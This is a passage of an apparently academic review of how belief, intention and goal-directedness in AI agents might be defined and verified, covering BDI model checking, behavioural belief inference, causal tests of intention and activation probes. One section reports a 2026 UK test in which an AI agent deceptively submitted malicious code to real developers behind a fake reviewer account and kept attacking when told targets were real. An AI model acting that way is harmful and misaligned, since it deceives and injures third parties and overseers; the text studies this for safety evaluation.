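The other approach starts with programs that already contain states the word "believes" can refer to. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores statements about the world in a belief base. It also keeps track of its goals and the plans it is carrying out. The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan.

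In AgentSpeak, one of the languages for writing such programs, a plan has a triggering event, a condition and a series of steps. The agent may start the plan only if the condition follows from its belief base. This let Vieira and colleagues define "believes" exactly, but only for AgentSpeak agents. In their version, each belief has tags that record where it came from. If an agent believes, on the word of one witness, that a husband is cheating, it can't start a plan that requires two named witnesses.

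Alechina and Logan extend the idea to agents with no explicit list of beliefs. The designer writes a fixed translation from the contents of the agent's memory into statements about the world. If the memory location for the thermometer holds 20, the agent believes that it is 20°C outside. The translation doesn't depend on the real temperature, so the agent can be wrong. It can also hold contradictory beliefs if it has two thermometers, or no belief about the temperature if its only thermometer breaks. In Jackson's terms, the translation is a recognition rule, and the people who write it usually also decided what each memory location was for.

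Under some definitions, an agent believes whatever follows from its belief base, so its beliefs depend on which logic is used. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent with two disagreeing thermometers would believe every statement and could sincerely assert anything. Alechina and Logan advise engineers to count as beliefs only the conclusions that the program's own rules actually produce, and only if the rules finish quickly enough. If engineers sample the agent every ten minutes, for example, these could be the conclusions its rules reach within ten minutes.

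### Checking a small agent

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a model checker for BDI programs. A model checker explores all the states a program can reach and looks for a run that breaks a given requirement. This one extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program, returns to each point where the run could have gone differently, and tries the alternatives.

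Requirements can include the term B(a, f), which means that agent a believes f. It is true when f follows from a's state by the rules of a's programming language. Other terms cover goals and intentions. An agent intends f if f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving f. The tool generally checks the requirement at the end of each reasoning cycle, which is one pass through the agent's routine for handling events and choosing what to do.

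Suppose the garden agent now has a belief base and three plans:

- When the sensor turns wet, add "raining" to the belief base.
- When the sensor turns dry, remove "raining".
- When the user asks about the weather and "raining" is in the belief base, send "it is raining".

To keep the example small, the agent handles one event or takes one step per cycle, and its outbox holds only a message sent in the current cycle. The sincerity requirement becomes

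*always: "it is raining" is in the outbox implies B(agent, raining)*

The third plan seems to guarantee this, since it checks the belief base. But a model checker would find the following run.

| Cycle | Event or step | Belief base afterwards | Outbox afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor turns wet | raining | empty |
| 2 | The user asks, and the agent adopts the plan to answer | raining | empty |
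| 3 | The sensor turns dry | empty | empty |
| 4 | The agent sends its answer | empty | "it is raining" |

The agent checked its belief when it adopted the plan but had dropped the belief by the time it sent the message. The programmer can fix this by attaching the condition to the sending step as well, which Dennis and colleagues' framework allows. The agent then sends the message only if "raining" is in the belief base at that moment, and sending leaves the belief base unchanged. The sensor, the belief, the pending plan and the outbox each have two possible values, giving at most sixteen combinations. The agent can't reach any combination in which the message is in the outbox and the belief is missing.

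That proves the sincerity requirement for this agent, and the proof still holds if there is a sprinkler. An agent that reports rain because of the sprinkler is sincere but mistaken, a case Wooldridge's rule could not allow.

Larger agents have far more states. Dennis and colleagues describe their tool as slow and tested a simplified bidding protocol with at most six agents. The user must also write a model of the environment.

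### Whether the list does the work of belief

Singh objected that a data structure named *beliefs* might have little to do with how an agent behaves. The objection applies less to AgentSpeak, because its interpreter checks the belief base before starting any plan that has a condition. But an individual entry can still have little effect on behavior. Suppose the garden agent also closes the windows, but its plan for closing them depends on *w3*, an entry from a second sensor. If only the plan for answering the user checks "raining", that entry has no effect on whether the agent closes the windows.

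If the sensors disagree, this agent may tell the user that it is raining but leave the windows open, and it still passes the check. Yet *w3* is the entry that guides what the agent does about rain, so it is a better candidate for the agent's belief. An engineer could add a requirement that the windows close whenever "raining" is in the belief base, which the model checker could also verify. But the engineer has to decide which uses an entry must have to count as a belief.

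Alechina and Logan's own example of a verified agent has a different gap. A vacuum-cleaning agent has two rooms to clean and a battery that lasts for one room. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to achieve its goal after three rounds of its program, but in the formula, achieving the goal means only that the agent *believes* both rooms are clean. The agent adds the belief that a room is clean whenever it runs its suction, so the theorem holds even if the dust bag is full and the rooms stay dirty. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. Dennis and colleagues' language has a separate term for what is true in the environment, so an engineer could also require that the agent believe a room is clean only when it is.

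### Building in a place for beliefs

Developers did not write a belief base into today's language models, but they could build other systems that have one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model proposes theories to explain the evidence, and its inference engine uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers. The system is supposed to have no goals of its own.

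LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, has since worked on a more detailed version. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the probability is 0.05.

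The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. For example, it is a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth is doing so is a separate variable that nobody has observed directly, and the Predictor must learn to give it a probability. Users could then ask about the Earth itself and get an answer that isn't a prediction of what people would say. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* presents this as a way to ask what the AI actually believes.

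The design also uses these probabilities to decide whether to release an answer. Ordinary code gets from the Predictor the probability that releasing the answer would cause certain specified harms. It compares this with the risk of releasing nothing, and withholds the answer if the difference is above a threshold. Engineers could check that code much as they would check the garden agent, and prove that the system never releases an answer when the estimated extra risk is above the threshold.

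The sincerity requirement is less useful here. If the system's assertion and its belief are the same probability, it can't violate the requirement. Bengio and colleagues instead call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate the Bayesian posterior and the effects of giving an answer don't influence that answer. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from a chosen starting point, the prior, and the training data. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading.

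This standard is independent of the Predictor's output, unlike a definition of belief as whatever the system answers. But computing the posterior exactly is generally intractable, so engineers can't routinely compare answers with it. The paper assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior.

### When part of the design is learned

The Predictor would itself be a neural network. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine. So although the designers decide where the beliefs go, the network learns in training what to do with the sentences that are supposed to express them.

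A network might learn to treat a plain statement x as meaning either that x is true, as intended, or that careful reference works would agree with x. The two readings match almost everywhere in the training data. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended reading, because a single fact can explain many reports in different languages and from different sources, and a divergent meaning would make the data harder to compress. This argument is fairly convincing for the boiling point of a chemical, since measurements can distinguish the two readings. It is weaker for the motives of a dead politician, where the data contain little besides what people wrote.

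Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption that needs testing. They concede that skill with language does not guarantee "the intended denotation". One test they suggest is checking whether a statement gets the same probability when paraphrased or translated. A network that had learned to estimate whether reference works would agree with a statement, rather than whether it is true, would probably pass this test.

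The network could also contain information that never reaches its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem, and they offer a safety argument that does not require a full solution:

*probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of training error, among untrained networks with random weights. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and the argument for a small C is that training never rewards an answer for its consequences. Both arguments are offered without measurements. The bound also has no term for what the network believes. "Dangerous" refers to the probability of harm once the Predictor is in use, so here the design relies on a requirement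 about effects.

Researchers have also been adding learned components to BDI agents. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey 98 papers on agents with this structure or a similar one, of which 50 use language models. Only seven concern belief revision, the step in which an agent should detect and resolve conflicts among its beliefs. They suggest that researchers avoid such steps because the steps ideally need formal checking, which most learned models hardly allow.

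How much trouble a learned component causes depends on its place in the agent. In some of these systems, a neural network interprets sensor data and its output goes into the belief base. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the agent simply has a false belief. A model checker can consider every possible output of the network and verify the rest of the program as before.

In other systems, the beliefs are a list of sentences that a language model reads before choosing what to do. Anyone can inspect the list, but no interpreter makes the model follow it. If the list includes "the door is locked" and the model plans a route through the door, the entry has no more effect than "raining" had in the agent that relied on *w3*. Researchers can change an entry and see whether the plan changes, but they learn this only for the cases they try.

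The survey also covers agents whose beliefs are only implicit in a network's weights. Their designers have assigned beliefs to a component without specifying which of its states corresponds to which belief, so a model checker has no entry to look up.

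## The view that belief, intention and goals can be defined by behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. On this view, it doesn't matter that a network has no entry where its beliefs and goals can be looked up. Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer takes this stance by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The player then expects it to capture an undefended queen, and is usually right, without knowing anything about the program.

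Interpretationism defines beliefs and desires by behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. In this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

Defining belief, intention and goals by behaviour requires assuming that the agent is rational. An agent that goes out without an umbrella may expect a dry day, may expect rain and want to get wet, or may expect rain, want to stay dry and act foolishly. Assuming rationality rules out the third explanation. More behaviour, such as whether the agent shuts its windows, may help to decide between the other two, though proofs show that some alternatives remain possible however much behaviour is observed.

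This improves on defining "Believes(p)" as "the system answers yes when someone asks it whether p", because it takes account of everything the system does. If a model calls a bridge safe but routes every lorry around it, the hypothesis that it believes the bridge is safe predicts its behaviour badly. A system may also have no beliefs at all, if no set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this as an open question for language models. They find the models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence that the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

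### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, tested part of that question experimentally. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that degree of belief should affect everything it says and recommends about the patient. They therefore asked a model many questions about the same case and checked whether a single degree of belief could account for the answers.

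The number is z, which lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief that some yes-or-no fact holds. It is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it and a statistician has to infer it from its effects. Each answer aⱼ depends on z in its own way:

*z ~ P, and aⱼ | z ~ Fⱼ(z), independently for each question j*

P describes how z varies from case to case, and Fⱼ gives the probability of each answer to question j once z is fixed. "Independently" means that the answers have nothing in common except z, so any agreement between them must come from z.

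With no restriction on Fⱼ, this would be an empty theory. A number can have as many decimal digits as anyone likes, so the first digit of z could record the answer to the first question, the second digit the answer to the second, and so on. Such a z could encode any pattern of answers, however contradictory, and there would be no point in calling it a belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore require monotonicity: as z rises, the model must become more likely to choose the action that suits the fact's being true. For a yes-or-no decision they use

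*log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ > 0*

where the log-odds of a probability q is log(q / (1 − q)). The two fitted constants determine the tipping point, which is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and βⱼ determines how sharply the model switches there. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the model's average report at a given z has to equal z, which gives z its scale.

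They used three domains. In the first, a model sees details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history, and the fact in question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the description of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions will produce the higher average result.

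Each domain has 500 cases, with 16 outputs per case. Three are probability assessments: a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 are decisions. One is a simple choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 present four cutoffs in three equivalent ways.

| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | The same choice as a bet on disease | The same choice as costs | Consistent answer if z = 0.15 |
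|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2 points or lose 1 | a missed case costs 2 times a needless screening | no |
| 20% | win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times | no |
| 10% | win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times | yes |
| 5% | win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times | yes |

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On each test case they inferred z from the three assessments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but weakly and very noisily.

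Smolin and Wilder tried loosening the theory by giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, and by allowing a nonlinear relationship between z and the decisions. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. They also fitted the theory on two domains and two ways of presenting the choice, then predicted decisions in the remaining domain with the remaining presentation. These predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, so the theory probably captures more than the models' habits of answering particular questions.

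Critics of belief attribution often point to framing effects, in which a model changes its decision when the same choice is worded differently. Smolin and Wilder found almost no framing effects in the strongest models but strong ones in weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent cutoff. They argue that even in the weaker models, a single z can explain all the answers if each wording has its own threshold. This is a reasonable defence of degrees of belief, but it gives up some of the rationality in the definition, because a system with different thresholds for the same choice isn't following one rule. They don't call the reluctance to bet irrational, since it could be risk aversion.

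### Sincerity with an inferred belief

An engineer could use this method to write a version of the sincerity requirement:

*in at least 95% of cases drawn from Q: if the system asserts p, then ẑ ≥ 0.5*

Q is a stated collection of cases, and ẑ is the estimate of z from the system's decisions alone. A model would violate the requirement if it told a doctor that the patient has kidney disease but declined to recommend screening at any of the four cutoffs. The estimate leaves out the assertion because the test would otherwise partly compare the assertion with itself.

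The requirement no longer says "always", and the word would be hard to restore because the estimate of z has errors even for the best models. Smolin and Wilder established the estimate's accuracy only for yes-or-no facts and single decisions, so a requirement about a model that negotiates contracts for a week would need new evidence.

The scale of z is also a problem because the model's own probability reports determine it. If the model inflated all of its reports in the same way, z would be inflated too, and the model's decisions would look overcautious while its reports looked fine. An engineer can avoid this by reading the belief directly from the decisions. If the model screens a patient at the 10% cutoff but not at the 20% cutoff, its believed probability is between 10% and 20%. This assumes that the model follows the cutoffs it is given, which the engineer would have to defend separately.

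Asking the model for a probability takes fewer queries, and for the best models that single number gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. This is some evidence that models report what they believe, but none of the three domains gave them an obvious reason to mislead. A model with such a reason could presumably adjust its hypothetical bets to match its false reports.

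### Whose belief it is

In the requirement, "the system" could mean the model, which is identified by its weights and is the same across millions of conversations, or an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. Some philosophers would attribute beliefs to something in between, such as the persona that a model adopts across many conversations.

To compare a model with its instances, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from one piece of reasoning helped to predict the answers given after another, but evidence from the same piece usually helped more.

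It makes sense to say that a model tends to believe something, as one might say of a profession, but it makes more sense to attribute a definite belief to an instance of the model. A sincerity test should therefore test the instance that makes the assertion. Otherwise a model could pass on average even if its assertion in a particular conversation conflicts with everything else it would do in that conversation.

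Role-play is a harder case. Suppose a developer instructs a model to play a doctor who thinks that kidney disease is extremely rare. A capable model may answer all 16 questions in character. The fit would then be excellent, but the inferred z would seem to describe the character rather than the model. An interpretationist can accept this, because if the character decides which patients get screened, the character's beliefs predict those decisions, and any other beliefs matter little to the patients.

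The attribution then holds only while the system keeps the same persona. A developer who changes the instructions needs to test again, and a specification should state which instructions it covers. Smolin and Wilder did not vary the persona, so their results don't show how much of z would remain if it changed.

The hypothesis of rationality has had less success when models have to act over many steps. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn as text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each position, then used these values to predict moves they had left out of the inference. The predictions were right 45.2% of the time when the model reasoned before moving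 and 29.2% when it had to move at once. With four possible moves, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

That hardly counts as predicting "well enough", although the method may be partly at fault because it considered only one move ahead. In three failures that the researchers examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An interpretationist can call a few such cases lapses. If they were common, the question of whether the model believed the wall was there would have no good answer.

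### Intended and foreseen effects

An intention involves beliefs about what an action will cause, so a formal definition of intention needs a way to represent causes. One way is a causal influence diagram, which is a graph with three kinds of variable. Decision variables, drawn as squares, are what the agent chooses. Chance variables, drawn as circles, are other facts about the world. Utility variables, drawn as diamonds, are numbers that measure how well things go from the agent's point of view. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe the first before choosing.

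Each variable in the diagram, except the decisions, has a rule that gives its value, or the probability of each value, based on the variables that point to it. The agent supplies the rule for its decisions, called a policy. Because the arrows are causal, an analyst can also intervene on a variable by setting its value directly, then work out the effects on the variables downstream.

With this machinery a simple idea becomes precise. If someone acts in order to bring about an outcome, and they learn that the outcome will happen anyway, they lose that reason to act. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, built a definition on this idea, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised it. On the revised definition, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes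 Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

*expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed*

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. "Guaranteed" means that the analyst sets the variables in Y to the values they would have had under π. An agent intends a single outcome if it belongs to such a set.

The shortened medical leaflet from the first section can serve as a test. Suppose patients finish the short version but some misunderstand it, while they give up on the full version but nobody misunderstands it. Two systems choose the short version, and each loses 1 for the effort of shortening the leaflet. The helpful system gains 10 if patients finish the leaflet and loses 2 if some misunderstand it. The misleading system gains 10 if some misunderstand it and neither gains nor loses if they finish.

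| Expected utility of | Helpful system | Misleading system |
|---|---|---|
| the short leaflet | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| the full leaflet | 0 | 0 |
| the full leaflet, with misunderstanding guaranteed | −2 | 10 |
| the full leaflet, with finishing guaranteed | 10 | 0 |

If patients were guaranteed to misunderstand, the helpful system would have no reason to write the full leaflet, because −2 is less than 7. It foresees the misunderstanding without intending it. If patients were guaranteed to finish, it would have a reason to write the full leaflet, because 10 is more than 7, so it intends that they finish. The results are reversed for the misleading system, which would write the full leaflet to avoid the effort of shortening it if patients were going to misunderstand anyway.

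The condition about smaller sets prevents side effects from counting as intended. If the analyst guarantees both outcomes at once, the helpful system gets 8 from the full leaflet, which also beats 7. Without the condition, the misunderstanding would count as intended merely because it was guaranteed along with the finishing.

Sets of outcomes matter because an agent can have several reasons for one action. In an example by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb and values the deaths of Rufus and Sibella equally. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A test that guaranteed only one death at a time would therefore classify neither as intended.

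Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition misidentifies what an agent intends in some cases where the agent can't affect the outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that scores when its user watches, and scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, an agent intends only the best outcome possible under its policy. The recommender would therefore intend the watching that happens while the user sleeps, which it can't influence, but not the watching its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome according to its own model of the world.

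Under both definitions, the analyst chooses the alternatives that an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This seems to match how people talk, but two engineers could choose different alternatives and disagree about whether a system had broken a rule. A specification that bans an intention should therefore state which alternatives to compare the system's action with.

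The requirement should also specify whether foreseen side effects are acceptable. In law, a nearly certain side effect sometimes counts as intended, such as the deaths of those on board when someone blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Under a ban on intended deception in this sense, the helpful system could keep producing its leaflet even if half the patients misunderstood it, so long as the system gained enough from their finishing.

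The diagrams do allow one kind of proof, that an agent does not intend a particular outcome. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if some path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An engineer who knows the diagram can check this without any numbers. For example, a recommender can't intend to change its users' preferences if its utility doesn't depend on changes in them, directly or through other variables. For a trained network, however, nobody has specified the utility variable, and the training reward may be the wrong choice for it.

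### Guaranteeing an outcome in practice

Ward and colleagues compare behaviour instead of utilities when a system's utility is unknown. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system's policy changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome, subject to the same condition about smaller sets. They prove that this agrees with the original definition when the system always maximises its expected utility, whatever the tester changes, and leaves its default policy only if another policy has strictly higher expected utility.

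Testers could apply this to the leaflet, for example by telling the system that a nurse will read the whole leaflet aloud to every patient. Shortening it would then be pointless for the helpful system but not for the misleading one.

Ward and colleagues use this view to reinterpret a well-known experiment. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles to collect a coin, and in training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. So it had not been running there to get the coin, even though its reward in training came from the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

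They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple".

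The banana test shows how an intention can belong to a role. GPT-4 had the intention because of a line in its instructions, and would lose it if that line were removed. That doesn't make it false to say the model had the intention, because it did what someone with that intention would do, at least in these few exchanges.

GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives and saw no point once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

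The sentence that was supposed to guarantee an outcome also gave the model new information. This could happen in almost any test that uses a prompt. In the ambulance test, the mention of the ambulance might just have moved the conversation on to the next piece of first-aid advice. Testers can reduce the problem by running a version that adds the same information without guaranteeing the outcome. For example, they could ask for the translation and mention C-4, but say that the user has no idea how to make it.

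### How strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a measure of how consistently a system pursues a goal. The measure applies Dennett's idea directly. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions better than chance by assuming it maximises that function.

To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, they consider every level of success it might have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction includes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. These are the maximum entropy policies, entropy being a measure of randomness. For a single decision D with n options, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

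*MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n)]*

where π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies and E is an average over what the system actually does. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of about 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

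A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a negative sign. They prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't affect the score, and that a system scores 0 for anything it can't influence.

When the goal is unknown, an analyst can choose some variables and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with agents in a small grid, and made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to four. The score for the real task fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score from the search stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if reaching those were its only goal. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the agent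 was optimised for.

The choice of variables can make the measure useless. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, every system that acts predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since one can always suppose that it wants to do what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be pointless. An engineer has to choose a variable in the world that the text affects, such as what a user buys. If the system is pursuing something else, the score may be misleadingly low.

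Suppose a regulator wanted to limit how far a news recommender steers its readers' politics, and required

*MEG with respect to readers' political views ≤ 0.05*

Given a good survey, the terms have reasonable rules for recognising when they apply. But the search method for an unknown goal may miss the best utility function, so it computes only a lower bound, and a low result would not prove that the true value is below the limit. The tester must also be able to try different policies in the recommender's environment, and records of what the recommender did are not enough for that.

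MEG also depends on the situations in which it is measured. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent that ignored the coin would presumably have scored well for the goal of collecting it, because the agent reached the coin nearly every time. A goal, as this reference uses the term, has to persist when circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions, such as moving the coin, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to later work.

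### Telling a model that its target is real

Testers can also keep the task fixed and try to change what the model believes about it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this in 2026 after one of its tests went wrong.

In July, AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into imitation company networks, with the model developers' safety filters switched off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook two software developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets. It submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, then created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. The developer who received the code rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent concluded in its written reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub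 was probably real, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

The attack would be less sinister if the agent falsely believed that the developers were simulated, because it would not have intended to harm a real person. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man on his way to kill his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

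If that were the whole explanation, the agent should attack less often once it learns that the target is real. AISI replayed the scenario in simulation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the replays, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

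Since the rate didn't change, the model probably kept believing that the person was simulated despite what AISI told it, or was willing to attack someone it believed to be real, or both. The rate alone can't show which. In the replays, the person was in fact simulated.

Its answers to direct questions only slightly favour the first explanation. The instance answering a question is not the instance carrying out an attack, and Smolin and Wilder found that the probability a model assigns to the same case can change considerably depending on the reasoning it has just produced. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that Mythos 5 often reasoned during the task that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this.

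Those justifications might express a belief, or they might be text the model produces when it attacks, whatever the evidence. An interpretationist would ask whether the belief that the target is simulated predicts anything else the model does. Evaluators could stop a run shortly before the attack, make many copies of it, and give the copies other decisions that depend on whether the developer is real, such as whether to warn the developer once the exercise is over. If the copies that treat the developer as real attack less than the others, the belief matters to the attack. If they attack just as often, it's hard to see the claim about simulation as the reason for the attack.

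The replay gives less information about intention, because AISI changed what the model was told about the target and did not guarantee any outcome. To apply Ward and colleagues' test, evaluators could tell the agent that the developer will accept the code without looking at it. If the agent then no longer uses the fake reviewer, it had intended to deceive the developer to get the code accepted. Harm to the developer would probably be a side effect, since the agent gained nothing from it. A ban on intended deception would therefore cover this attack, but a ban on intended harm could permit it.

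Engineers can meanwhile require that a model never attack anyone it has been told is a real outsider. Mythos 5 broke that rule in the replays, regardless of what it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

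## The view that these states can be found in a network's internal representations

AISI could not tell from Mythos 5's conduct whether the model believed that its targets were simulated or only wrote that they were. This would be even harder with a system that was hiding its beliefs, since it could choose both its answers and its decisions to support the same false account. Some researchers therefore look for beliefs in a network's activations. They reason that a system's beliefs are facts about how it works, so they should leave a trace in its computation even when its conduct doesn't reveal them.

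Language models trained to keep a word secret illustrate the idea. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) examined 20 small models that other researchers had trained for a guessing game. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. To give good hints, the network has to compute something that depends on the word, and anyone with access to the network can record what it computes.

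Another argument for this view is that researchers can examine a network's internal workings more fully than a person's. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering a bet and paying out the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it may not care about money anyway. But researchers can read every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a person. Singh's objection still stands, though, until someone supplies a rule for inferring beliefs from a network's internal workings.

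### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes detecting a concept in a network from detecting an attitude to a proposition, such as belief. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we would still need to know the network's attitude to it. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, suppose one for the sake of argument, or be trying to cause one.

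Chalmers would like to see a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. An engineer could then use the log to check the sincerity requirement, by comparing each assertion with the judgements logged at the time. Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable way to produce such a log.

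Theories of what makes an internal state represent something mostly rely on what Chalmers calls information and use. A state represents cats under the information principle if it tends to occur when there are cats, and under the use principle if it steers later processing and behaviour towards cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and a state's use often fits several interpretations, so many philosophers now want a theory to use both principles.

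### A probe as a recognition rule

Probes start from information. The simplest kind gives the sincerity requirement a candidate designation:

*Believes(p) holds when w·h(p) + b ≥ t*

Here h(p) is the list of activations at a chosen place in the network as it reads the statement p, often at the last word and in a middle layer. The list w gives the weight of each activation in the score, and w·h(p) is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the score, and t is the threshold. Real networks have thousands of activations at each place, but this example uses three, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and t = 0.

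| Statement p | h(p) | w·h(p) + b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3 | believes |
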